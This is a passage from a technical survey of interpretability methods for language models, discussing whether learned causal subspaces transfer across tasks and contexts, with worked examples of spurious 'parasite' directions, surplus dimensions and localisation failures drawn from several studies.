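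They also note that other languages form these constructions differently and would be a valuable test. The studies of arithmetic and mental spaces use English prompts too, so none of this work shows whether a subspace learned in English would function in another language.

### Moving a sum into a question about months

A more direct way to test whether two tasks use the same variable is to take its value from one task and insert it into the other. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the model answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by ordinary addition. August is the eighth month, so the model would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February.

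They trained separate subspaces for addition, months, weekdays and hours, then copied the state from a months question into an addition prompt at layer 18, within the combined subspaces of both tasks. In more than 60% of cases the model wrote the predicted sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never wrote a month. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but the patch produced different numbers for them. Even for months questions that the model had answered wrongly, the patch produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

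In the opposite direction, inserting the state for 6 + 8 into a months question should produce February. For months, these patches succeeded about as often as the model answers such questions correctly without patching. The success rate was at least 40% for all three kinds of calendar or clock question.

This result shows that the two tasks' values are largely interchangeable. A shared output direction can't easily explain this, because a direction that favoured the word "February" would not make the model write 14. But the patch includes a subspace trained on the receiving task, so this isn't direct transfer, and it doesn't show that the addition subspace alone would work on months.

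Feucht and colleagues also ran a test closer to direct transfer. They trained linear probes on addition alone to read the periodic features of the sum, then used the probes' directions to set a different sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed to the predicted ones, but they had chosen which features to set partly by their overlap with each task's own subspace, and had to amplify those features tenfold. Amplification that strong can change a model's output through directions it doesn't normally use, so this result is less convincing than the exchange of natural values.

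Evidence that doesn't depend on a learned patch supports the same conclusion. Setting 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. The neurons that write most strongly into the months and weekdays subspaces are all among these 28.

### What partial transfer can mean

If a frozen subspace has a normalised transfer of 0.5, one explanation is that both settings use the same variable and the search captured it imperfectly. But a transfer of 0.5 does not mean that the subspace contains half of the variable, because accuracy has a threshold. For example, suppose a patch changes the answer only if it raises the target's score by at least 1. A subspace trained in the new setting raises it by 1.3. The reused subspace achieves 70% of that, or 0.91, so its accuracy is 0 even though it captures most of the effect.

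Incomplete patches may also contribute to the weak transfer from text to images. Juan and colleagues found that a change of result moves the state less in image prompts than in text, which they suggest partly explains the asymmetry in transfer. An incomplete patch would then be more likely to fail to change the answer. Reporting log-odds alongside accuracy would help identify such cases.

Another explanation is that the settings use different variables whose subspaces overlap. A single transfer score isn't enough to distinguish this from one variable that the learned subspace captures imperfectly. That requires pairs of inputs on which the candidate variables predict different answers, or an exchange of values between tasks, as in Feucht and colleagues.

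Trinley and colleagues used the first approach on pronouns, although they changed only the pairs and not the task. They froze subspaces for the pronoun bound to a person, the pronoun stereotypically associated with the person's occupation, and the latest pronoun. They then scored all three on sets of pairs in which two of the variables agree for the source. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the pattern clearly:

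| Frozen subspace | Binding and stereotype agree | Latest and stereotype agree | Binding and latest agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Latest pronoun | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The scores for the binding and stereotype subspaces rise and fall together, while those for the latest-pronoun subspace follow a different pattern. The researchers conclude that the first two behave like one overlapping subspace. The binding subspace's score of 0.94 does not by itself confirm the binding variable, because the stereotype subspace scored 0.81 on the same pairs. The pattern is less clear in Llama-3.1-8B, where all nine scores lie between 0.32 and 0.68.

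The remaining explanation is that the settings share only an output direction. Researchers can test this by keeping the output words and removing the variable. Boguraev and colleagues did so with the two types of verb, and Juan and colleagues did so by asking the model to repeat a digit. The verb control is evidence against a pure output direction, but the digit test shows that output directions account for part of the transfer.

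They can also make the variable and the output disagree, as in the control with two differently coloured paintings. That control would be easy to extend to tests of transfer between types of situation. If a subspace trained on hypothetical situations made the model report the colour that its own prompt assigns to someone's belief, rather than the colour in the source, a shared colour direction could not explain the result.

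## Can a spurious subspace pass the test?

A search can build a spurious subspace out of two real features that the network itself does not connect. If both features still work on the new prompts, the subspace will too. The case for direct transfer assumes that nothing inside the network helps a spurious subspace in this way. Such a subspace can arise with linear maps, and sometimes even with the plain rotations of DAS, so it doesn't require the unlimited freedom behind the theorem on arbitrary maps.

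### A patch that opens an unused route

A patch along a single direction changes the answer only if the base and source have different readings along that direction and moving the state along it affects the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a search can get these two properties from two different directions. One, which they call disconnected, varies with the input but has no effect on later layers. The other, which they call dormant, can change the output but has about the same reading on all normal inputs. A patch along the direction halfway between them turns a difference along the disconnected direction into movement along the dormant one.

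Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and it outputs twice the second number plus the third. The third number carries the signal, the first is disconnected and the second is dormant. Suppose x is 1 in the base and 5 in the source. Replacing the third number with its source value gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The two patches produce the same output for every base and source, so testing new values of x cannot distinguish them.

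Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, on the task about who gave whom an object. Earlier research had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second. These heads add this information to the running state that all layers share, and heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to select a name. The MLP of layer 8 lies between these two groups, and the earlier research had found that it hardly contributes to the task. It expands the state from 768 numbers to 3,072 and compresses the result back to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

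The next table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference, in log-odds, for the right name over the wrong one. At 100%, the preference averages zero.

| What the patch replaces | Fall in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
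| Whole running state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the running state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-choosing heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the MLP's activation along the learned direction removed nearly half of the preference, although replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated most of its effect. In a similar test, the direction in the residual stream kept about nine-tenths of its effect.

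The test sentences used a template, names, objects and places that never occurred in training. The MLP direction's effect therefore persisted under a larger change than the one that exposed the fit to the untrained Pythia model. This makes sense, because in every sentence of this kind, the MLP receives the position signal and the name-choosing heads respond to it. New names did expose ordinary overfitting when the researchers trained on sentences with only two names, because the effect was much larger on those sentences than on others.

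Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on an MLP with random weights. They measured how each patch changed this MLP's output and added that change to the real MLP's output. The direction they found had an even larger effect than the one in the real MLP. Such a direction seems to exist because of the MLP's position in the network, regardless of what the MLP has learned. They therefore expect to find one in most MLPs that lie between two parts of a network that communicate.

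### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Real inputs produce states that vary in many directions, and nothing in training keeps this variation out of directions that later layers ignore. So a direction that faithfully carries a variable will usually have a disconnected part too. If removing that part weakens the patch, the weakening reflects the network's geometry and doesn't show that the direction is spurious.

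To show this, they apply the removal test to the third hidden number in the copying network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful. The part of (0, 0, 1) that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector in the patch raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so 20% of the effect remains.

But this figure depends on the length of the vector. A patch along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and Makelov and colleagues define their test that way. After rescaling to length 1, the patched state is (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the faithful direction keeps its whole effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, which is wrong for this network. Their broader point about the example still holds, because the spurious direction also keeps its whole effect after rescaling. Without rescaling, the spurious direction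 keeps 40% of its effect, more than the faithful direction does. When the output is a single number, the removal test can't distinguish the spurious direction from the faithful one.

The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions and the two learned directions gave very different results. The comparison is not exact, however, because no direction in the running state is irrelevant to all later layers. Makelov and colleagues therefore removed only the part that has no effect on three particular heads.

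Wu and colleagues also object that switching 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. In their own replication, again with an unseen template, the IIA was 4% in the MLP and 70% in the running state. They add that the preference can fall by half while the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several heads contribute to the answer in such circuits, so one component rarely switches it alone, but three contributions of this size together would. This is a good reason to take the effect seriously, but a researcher who relied on IIA would have rejected the MLP direction without a transfer test.

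Success rates were much higher in a second experiment, where patches changed facts that GPT2-XL recalled, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower. But Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, so they did not test whether these stronger spurious directions transfer. The spurious direction that did transfer was weak. Wu and colleagues reply that a direction trained on one pair only supports a trivial algorithm that returns the source's answer, and that it would probably fail on other facts.

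The two sides also disagree about what the MLP contains. After a rotation of its hidden numbers, the copying network computes x − x + x, and the "spurious" direction becomes one of the copies of x. Wu and colleagues treat this as a second valid description of the same network. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the copying network, and they admit to having no definition of a true explanation. For GPT-2, they find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating parts holds two variables that cancel out. Their best evidence is the experiment with random weights, since a direction that appears whatever the layer has learned is little evidence of what it has learned. Atticus Geiger co-authored both the reply and Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), the conference version of the original paper.

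### Gender that seems to control verbs

Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the running state, because all earlier results at that token pass through it and no component can bypass the patch. Parasite features can occur there too. Sutter and colleagues note that a variable in an algorithm has an input side, which sets its value, and an output side, which its value affects. A parasite feature combines two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that steers the output. The separating direction may be one that the network uses for something else, unlike a disconnected direction, and the steering direction can vary on ordinary inputs, unlike a dormant one. Sutter and colleagues regard the cases that Makelov and colleagues found as a special type of parasite.

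Their thought experiment begins with a language model that makes verbs agree with subjects in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so the model's behavior doesn't change. A map that links this neuron to the direction for number can then make the model appear to use "are" when the subject is a woman and "is" when it is a man.

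A two-number version shows when this works. The first coordinate is gender, −s for a man and +s for a woman, and nothing reads it. The second is number, −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and the model writes "are" if it is positive and "is" if it is negative. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 changes the number coordinate to

n_new = (n_base + n_source)/2 + (g_source − g_base)/2

where n and g are the number and gender coordinates. If the base is a man and the source a woman, the second term is s. The false rule then predicts "are", which is hardest to achieve when both subjects are singular. In that case n_new = −1 + s, so s has to exceed 1. With a woman as the base and a man as the source, the hardest case is two plural subjects, and s again has to exceed 1.

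| Base and source | Rule predicts | n_new if s = 3 | n_new if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man from woman, both singular | are | 2 | −0.5 (fails) |
| Man from woman, one of each | are | 3 | 0.5 |
| Man from woman, both plural | are | 4 | 1.5 |
| Woman from man, both singular | is | −4 | −1.5 |
| Woman from man, one of each | is | −3 | −0.5 |
| Woman from man, both plural | is | −2 | 0.5 (fails) |

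With s = 3, the parasite scores 100% on pairs that differ in gender, for both singular and plural subjects. It would score the same with other nouns and in other sentences, as long as s stays above 1. In a context where s = 0.5, it fails when the base is a singular man and the source a singular woman, and when the base is a plural woman and the source a plural man. If all combinations are equally common, its IIA is still 75%, compared with 50% for a patch that does nothing. A researcher could easily mistake this result for partial transfer of a real variable.

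The rule fails on pairs of the same gender. If base and source are both plural men, the gender term is zero and the model writes "are" whatever the value of s, although the rule predicts "is". No patch is needed to see this, because the model already writes "are" after "the men".

### When a linear map can do this

Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite whenever the two directions exist and the states are separated well enough. The map takes the difference between source and base along the separating direction, multiplies it by a factor λ and adds the result along the steering direction. If the two directions are perpendicular, the proof needs a λ with

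(m + t)/(2d) < λ < gap/spread

Along the separating direction, the states of one class lie above +d and those of the other lie below −d, and spread is the largest difference between two states of the same class. Along the steering direction, a reading above +t or below −t determines the output, m is the largest reading of any state, and gap is the smallest distance from any state to either threshold. The lower limit makes λ large enough for a change of class to push every state across the thresholds, while the upper limit prevents a pair of the same class from causing a crossing. With d = 2, spread = 0.2, m = 1, t = 0.5 and gap = 0.3, any λ between 0.375 and 1.5 satisfies both limits.

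A rotation can't amplify, because it reads and writes along the same direction. Sutter and colleagues therefore need the stricter condition d > m + t for rotations, along with a limit on the variation within each class. In the gender example, m is 1 and t can be arbitrarily small, so the threshold for pairs that differ in gender is still s > 1.

Amplification also affects transfer. If a linear map reads only gender and writes only number, a change of gender moves the number coordinate by 2sλ, and the parasite passes only if this movement exceeds 1. With λ = 0.5, the movement is 3 in the first context (s = 3) but only 0.5 in the second (s = 0.5), so the parasite fails in the second. With λ = 3, the movement is still 3 in the second context, so the parasite passes in both.

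The proof works only if the network already follows the algorithm without a patch, a condition that the theorem does not state. The proof shows that a patch between two inputs of the same class leaves the network's output unchanged, so the patched output matches the algorithm only if the original output did. The gender rule doesn't meet this condition, because patching an input about one woman into itself leaves the verb as "is". The theorem therefore applies to hypotheses that fit the network's normal answers, which are the ones that researchers usually test.

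It is also hard to decide when two directions count as unrelated. Sutter and colleagues use the term informally. They think two directions generally count as unrelated if the two concepts have no causal connection in the training data, as with gender and verb number, or if moving along the separating direction does not affect the point at which the steering direction changes the output. Cases that meet neither condition will need judgement.

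### What the searches found

Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations in their experiments. Each map rotates the state, then stretches the first two coordinates by different amounts along two perpendicular axes. The patch replaces the first resulting coordinate. Sutter and colleagues know of no other work that uses this class of maps.

In the agreement task, all the subjects were singular, and the goal of the search was to make gender control the verb. The score is the change in log-odds between singular and plural verbs. In Pythia-1B, the new maps had a strong effect, and rotations had a weaker but nontrivial one. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best scores were 2.83 with the new maps and 2.03 with rotations, so the odds shifted about 17-fold and 8-fold. In GPT2-medium, rotations did slightly better than the new maps, with 2.53 against 2.46, so a parasite does not always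 need the extra stretch.

Like other log-odds scores, these don't measure how often the answer changed. The training was also less strict than the gender rule. Under the rule, two singular women should give "are", but for pairs of the same gender the search's target was to leave the odds unchanged.

The addition task is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. Mueller and colleagues had failed to find the carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B using rotations. Sutter and colleagues added the stretch and could then control the carry, most reliably at layer 20. A researcher might have concluded that the earlier maps were too rigid to find the carry and that the new one had found it.

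Three further results make this unlikely:

- The same method could make the carry add or subtract any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with an accuracy of at least 96.6%. Nobody thinks the model uses a carry to add 3, so success with 10 is poor evidence that it uses one to add 10.
- The researchers moved states to many points in the two-dimensional plane that the map had found and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry lay apart along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. When they did the same for real number agreement, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions for their own verbs.
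- Removing the plane from the state lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.

The last result is the weakest, because other parts of a network can compensate for a missing part. Together, the experiments show that this particular alignment is poor evidence that the model has a carry, whether or not it does.

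For both tasks, the test pairs were new but came from the same kind of prompt as the training pairs. *Parasite Features* tests on a new distribution only in a third task, which uses sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is". The search linked the noun's topic to the sentiment, so that entertainment meant positive and food meant negative. Training used nouns such as "movie" and "dinner", while the test used new nouns, such as "concert" and "breakfast", and new adjectives.

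The parasite still worked, shifting the odds by a factor of about 37 at layer 22 on pairs that differed in topic. Llama presumably distinguishes food from entertainment for words that the search never saw, and it has a direction for sentiment that does not depend on particular adjectives. Both halves of the parasite generalised, so the whole did too. This is not a complete pass, because the sentence template stayed the same and Sutter and colleagues again report odds, not switched answers. But changing the vocabulary is the same kind of change as changing the names in the Pythia experiment, and here it did not expose the spurious subspace.

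### Which changes break the link

Transfer rules out a spurious subspace only if the new prompts break the link that the subspace depends on. For a parasite, either the separating direction has to stop separating the inputs clearly enough, or the steering direction has to stop steering the output. How unusual the prompts look is a poor guide to whether this will happen. The effects for the gender rule would be as follows.

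| Change | Effect on the link | Does it expose the parasite? |
|---|---|---|
| Other nouns with a clear gender | None | No |
| Another sentence, with gender encoded as strongly as before | None | No |
| A context that encodes gender weakly | The push may be too small | On some pairs, unless the map amplifies enough |
| Verbs that don't show number, such as "walked" | Nothing to steer | No, because the rule makes no prediction |
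| A language whose verb number uses another direction | The steering half is lost | Yes, but a real variable could fail too |

The researcher can measure both halves on the new prompts before running any patch. If the inputs are still as far apart along the learned subspace, and a push of the usual size still changes the output, a parasite should pass and the researcher will learn little from the test. For the carry, this is probably true of new numbers and new wording. A question such as "Is the sum of 27 and 64 above 85?" is more promising. Removing the carry turns 91 into 81, so the answer should change to "no", but a direction that only shifts the number about to be written by 10 would not change the answer.

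Even this question might not rule out a spurious direction. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model already represents the sum at layer 18, in a form that other tasks can use. If the steering direction at layer 20 changes that sum, it will also change answers that depend on the sum. The direction would then pass the test even though the model never used a carry to compute the sum.

### Checks that need no new distribution

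The easiest check uses pairs in which the base and source have the same value of the hypothesised variable but differ in other ways, so the answer should still match the algorithm's prediction. Two plural men are enough to refute the gender rule. In the sentiment task, patches between two nouns of the same topic still changed the log-odds by about 1.5 on average, partly because training rewarded such shifts. However, a parasite that meets the theorem's conditions has no effect on these pairs, so a carry parasite could pass this check.

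Testing the input side and the output side separately is more likely to expose such a spurious subspace. In the gender example with s = 3, take a singular man as the base and a singular woman as the source. Patching the gender coordinate, alone or together with number, gives (3, −1), and the verb stays "is". Patching number alone changes nothing, because both subjects are singular. Only the diagonal patch produces "are", because it mixes the two coordinates. If the variable were real, patching both coordinates in full would also change the verb.

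Makelov and colleagues ran a check of this kind on a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP. They split each direction into the part that later layers ignore and the rest, then patched the 200-dimensional subspace that contains all the parts. Preference fell by 17%, compared with 62% when they patched the original subspace. For a similar subspace in the running state, the fall went from 190% to 200%. Because this check keeps the ignored parts in the patch, it is less open to the objection that a faithful direction may have such parts too. But it depends on splitting the subspace in the right place. In the copying network, patching the first two numbers together gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, but a split based only on what affects the output would not have shown this.

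It also helps to find out which parts of the network write to the direction and which read it. Makelov and colleagues did this for their direction in the running state. Only the four heads that earlier research had identified wrote different values to it depending on the order of the names. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the one to which the name-choosing heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The MLP patch pushed the running state along nearly the same direction, but the unpatched MLP hardly wrote to it.

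A good way to build a false variable as a control is to keep the input side of the real hypothesis and replace only the output side, as Sutter and colleagues did when they tried to make a carry add 3 or 7.

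## Does a failed transfer show that the variable was never real?

A subspace for a real variable can fail a transfer test. A score near the floor on new prompts may mean that the subspace was only a task-specific fit. It may also have one of the causes below, none of which shows that the network lacks the variable on the original prompts.

| Cause of the low score | Check |
|---|---|
| The search never found a working subspace | Look at its score on the original prompts |
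| The subspace contains the variable and surplus directions | Remove the directions that training did not constrain and score again |
| The variable is at another layer or token | Patch the whole state at the original location |
| The network solves the new prompts in another way | Find the inputs on which the hypothesis holds |
| The network gets the new prompts wrong | Score its right and wrong answers separately |

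Several of these can apply at once. The original score and the network's own answers are easy to look up, so it makes sense to check them before searching for subtler causes.

### A search that never worked

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton trained Boundless DAS on two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from the end of supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and one from the end of all post-training. The variable was the carry into one column of a four-digit sum. Dalton chose pairs in which changing this carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. For instance, 2314 + 1523 = 3837 has no carry into the tens column. With one, the answer would be 3847.

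The search used 1,024 training pairs and tried four layers and two token positions, with three random starts for the best of these. On the 256 pairs that Dalton used to choose the final subspace, IIA was 3.1% for the earlier version of the model and 9.4% for the later one. On 64 further pairs, it was 1.6% for the earlier version and 12.5% for the later one.

These last two figures can't be used to measure transfer, because there was no working subspace to transfer. Dividing them by the earlier scores would make it look as if one subspace lost half its effect and the other transferred perfectly, but 1.6% of the 64 pairs is only one pair, and 12.5% is eight. The 64 pairs were also the same kind of problem as the training pairs, so they would not have tested transfer to a new context even if a subspace had worked.

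Normalised transfer does not detect this kind of failure, because its floor and ceiling both come from the new context. Researchers can guard against it by setting a minimum score on the original prompts in advance. They then exclude any subspace that scores below the minimum from the transfer test, and do not treat its failure as evidence for or against the variable.

The reason the search failed is less clear. Linear probes could partly read the incoming carry at the end of the prompt, with 71% to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Dalton also replaced the complete states of the eight tokens before the relevant column, at a layer that had done well in a preliminary comparison, but this produced the predicted answer on none of 64 pairs. Poor optimisation can't explain this failure, because whole-state patching involves no search. The carry may be spread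 over more tokens than the patch covered, or the model may not use a carry in the way the hypothesis assumes.

Another of Dalton's experiments suggests that the model can get a carry from more than one place. When the model wrote out its working, blocking its attention to the phrase that applied a carry changed the column's digit hardly more often than blocking its attention to a random phrase. Blocking the preceding phrase as well disrupted the fully trained model more than blocking random pairs of phrases did. A patch at a few tokens might not change such a second source.

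### Surplus directions

A subspace can also score perfectly on its training prompts and still contain directions that have nothing to do with the variable. The patch adds PΔ to the base state, where Δ = h_source − h_base, so the search learns about the projection P only through the differences Δ in its training pairs. Suppose another projection Q satisfies

QΔ = PΔ for every training pair.

P and Q then give the same patched states, answers and loss, so the loss does not favor either one in the search.

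For example, suppose a state consists of a price, a number that is always 0, and a delivery fee. The network answers "yes" if the price plus the fee exceeds 6, and the hypothesised variable is the price. If the fee is 4 in every training prompt, the training states differ only along the first axis, e1. Projecting onto e1 copies the source's price into the base. Projecting onto the plane of e1 and the third axis, e3, also copies the fee, but this has no effect because both fees are 4. With (1, 0, 4) as the base and (5, 0, 4) as the source, both projections give (5, 0, 4), and the network answers "yes".

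Now suppose fees vary in the new context, and the source is (5, 0, 0). Swapping the price alone should still give (5, 0, 4) and "yes". Projecting onto e1 does this, but projecting onto the plane gives (5, 0, 0), and the network outputs "no". The plane fails the transfer test although it contains the network's real variable.

The learned subspace can also be too small. If the network stored high prices partly along e3, and no high prices occurred in training, e1 alone would fail on high prices even though it is part of the variable.

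If a subspace has k dimensions and the training differences span only s dimensions, at least k − s independent directions in the subspace are surplus in this sense. They are perpendicular to every training difference, so removing them would not change any patched state in training. The 1,024 pairs in the carry study give at most 1,024 independent differences if the patch edits one token per pair. The subspace for the earlier version of the model had 2,137 dimensions, so at least 1,113 of them were surplus.

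Adding training pairs from the same template may not help much, because the new differences may lie mostly along the same directions. In real networks, states usually vary at least a little in every direction, so training constrains the surplus directions only weakly, and they stay close to where the random starting rotation put them. We should therefore expect searches from different starting points to agree on the original prompts but disagree on new ones, and this disagreement is a useful warning sign.

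Directions that do vary in training can also be surplus if later layers ignore them on the training data. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* defines the behavioural null-space as the set of changes that leave the output the same for every state under study. The paper calls a change a dormant behavioural change if it belongs to this set in one group of contexts but not in another.

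Its example is a small network with three possible answers, A, B and C. A patch adds the average difference between states of class A and class B, and the answer changes from B to A as intended. But for some inputs, the patch makes this change by activating a unit that no ordinary input activates. The answer also depends on a number v that represents the context. The patched network answers A when v is at most 0.75 and C when v is higher. Without the patch, no input leads to C unless v exceeds 1.25. Someone who tested the patch only at low values of v would not notice the problem.

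The same researchers tested whether unusual patched states predict poor transfer. They divided the classes of a synthetic task into two groups, trained an alignment on one and scored it on the other. They also measured how far the patched states were from natural ones during training, as the average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. Across 30 results, larger distances went with lower IIA on the new classes and accounted for 73% of its variation. The states had only two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise, so the relationship may be much weaker in a language model. But measuring the distance takes little compute and can be done before any transfer test.

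Researchers can check directly for surplus directions by trimming the subspace. They keep only the main directions along which the training differences vary, then score the trimmed version on both the original and new prompts. In the example, this reduces the plane to e1. The original score should barely change. If the score on new prompts rises, surplus directions caused at least part of the failure. Trimming uses only the original prompts, so it doesn't retrain the subspace on the new ones, but it also doesn't remove directions that varied in training but had no effect there.

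### Does block identifiability settle the choice?

A similar ambiguity arises in representations that encode each concept in a block of several coordinates. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that such blocks keep their causal meaning under any invertible change of coordinates within a block. Moving coordinates around also preserves that meaning if the labels that assign them to concepts move with them. They also prove that every other change of coordinates breaks at least one possible abstraction built on the blocks, although it may preserve a particular one.

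In the price example, it doesn't matter whether the search describes the plane by e1 and e3 or by the two diagonals between them, because a patch replaces the whole plane either way. Two searches that return different directions may therefore have found the same subspace, so researchers should compare the subspaces, not the individual directions.

But the theorem doesn't help to choose between e1 and the plane. Zaghw and colleagues assume that the researcher already knows which coordinates belong to each block, and their theorem assigns every block to a concept. To find out whether e3 belongs in the same block as the price, a researcher needs inputs in which the price and the fee vary separately.

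### The variable is at another layer or token

Even if the training differences constrain the subspace well, the patch may fail because it edits the wrong place. Whole-state patching, which Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend as a reference, can show whether the location still matters in the new context. If it changes the answer and patching the frozen subspace does not, the location is right but the subspace has the wrong directions. If neither changes the answer, the variable may be somewhere else.

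In tasks such as the three-number sum, whole-state patching would also swap in the third number. The researcher can avoid this by using pairs that agree on everything except the variable. With 2 + 3 + 4 as the base and 5 + 1 + 4 as the source, swapping the sum of the first two numbers should give 10, which is also the source's own answer, so whole-state patching is a fair reference.

A weak effect at one token still doesn't prove that the token plays no part in the computation. Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish complete cuts, which all the relevant information must pass through, from partial ones. If the base and source have the same length and matching positions, all the positions at one layer form a complete cut, so patching all of them has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. A single position is usually a partial cut, because later layers can still read the base's information at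 the other positions. In one of their examples, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb, and patching either word alone at layer 2 moves the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer.

Redundancy can hide the effect of a patch completely. Suppose two tokens each hold a copy of the variable, and the network answers "yes" if either copy is 1. If both copies are 1 in the base and 0 in the source, patching one of them leaves the answer at "yes". Patching the second as well changes it to "no". Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measure the effect of patching a region both on its own and when one other region at the same layer is already patched, and keep the larger result. This measure attributes the full change to each copy.

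*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) gives an extreme example. The prompts contained worked examples of one task, and the patches were meant to make a 28-layer Llama model do a different one. Probes were 100% accurate, but patching a single position never switched the task at any layer. Replacing the states at all the answer tokens of the worked examples switched it in up to 96% of cases at layer 8, for tasks with compatible output formats. The effect fell sharply by layer 12 and had almost disappeared by layer 16. The success rate averaged only 16.7% over all 56 task pairs, so patching the right location wasn't always enough.

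The best layer was about 30% of the way through each of the four models tested, such as layer 5 of 16 in the smallest Llama. This window is so narrow that a subspace fixed at one layer could fail if processing were even slightly delayed.

A change from text to images can move a variable in a less obvious way. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) patched image tokens to find out how models represent the left-to-right order of coloured squares. Information about the order was spread over the background tokens as well as the tokens that cover the squares. By around layer 23, all the information needed for the answer had reached the last token. Someone who patched only the squares could easily conclude that the model doesn't represent their order.

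### A hypothesis that holds for some inputs

Even at the right location, a network may use the hypothesised variable on some inputs and another method on others. A single IIA score averages over both. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the inputs on which the hypothesis works.

The method keeps only inputs that the network answers correctly, finds an alignment in the usual way, and patches every input into every other. Two inputs are connected if the swap gives the predicted answer in both directions. An algorithm then looks for large groups, called buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. A classifier learns to predict an input's bucket from the input's known properties or from the network's features. Patching every pair takes a lot of compute, since 512 inputs require 261,632 patches.

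To illustrate the method with a logic task, Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small to compute "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison between two tokens and is true half the time. A direction at layer 7 scored about 0.78 when tested as a representation of the final answer. In most inputs in the largest bucket, "A and B" was false, so the answer depended only on C. The direction therefore seems to encode C rather than the final answer.

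The score fits this reading. Suppose a subspace holds exactly C, and we score it as if it held the answer. When the source's C is true, which happens half the time, the patched network correctly outputs "true". When it is false, the network outputs the base's value of "A and B", while the hypothesis predicts the source's value. Each of these values is true a quarter of the time, so they agree in 10 of 16 cases if they are independent. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81. The subspace that looks like a flawed representation of the answer is therefore close to a perfect representation of C.

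This subspace can also appear to fail on new inputs because the mix of inputs has changed, even if nothing in the network has. If C were true in only 10% of the new inputs and "A and B" in half of them, the expected IIA would drop to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. If "A and B" were never true, it would rise to 1. A researcher could mistake the drop or the rise for evidence about transfer.

Gemma-2-2B-Instruct provides a more natural example. The prompt lists ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis is that the model finds the right sentence by its position in the list. Patching the whole state at the final token reliably changed this position for the first three sentences and the last one, but worked poorly for the six in between. Yet the model answers more than 98% of these questions correctly, so it must use something else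 for the middle of the list. The patch involved no learned subspace, so overfitting can't explain the failure.

A classifier given only the sentence's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used the model's features raised this to 98%. These figures matter more than the scores inside the original buckets, because the algorithm chose those buckets for their successful swaps.

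If a researcher trained a subspace on questions about the first few sentences and tested it on longer lists, the overall score would probably fall. Scoring the edges and the middle of those lists separately would show whether the hypothesis still held at the edges.

The IIA within a bucket should be compared with the score of a patch that does nothing, just as ordinary IIA should. Li and colleagues applied the method to a subspace for the language spoken in a city, trained on the RAVEL benchmark in Llama-3.1-8B. Its IIA was only 14.3% on held-out pairs, which used cities from the same dataset. The algorithm found buckets of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a patch that does nothing also passes. Li and colleagues note that swaps between languages mostly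 fail. The 98% is therefore not evidence that the subspace works for English and Spanish. The result for the edges of the list is more informative because it includes swaps between four different positions.

### The network gets the new inputs wrong

When a network fails on the new prompts, it may not be computing the variable on them, in which case even a faithful subspace contains no value to copy. Discarding the network's wrong answers removes this cause of failed transfer but also loses useful evidence. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) kept the wrong answers and asked whether patches can predict them.

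They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks and changed each task's prompts in two ways. The changes were meant to make mistakes more common without changing how the task is solved.

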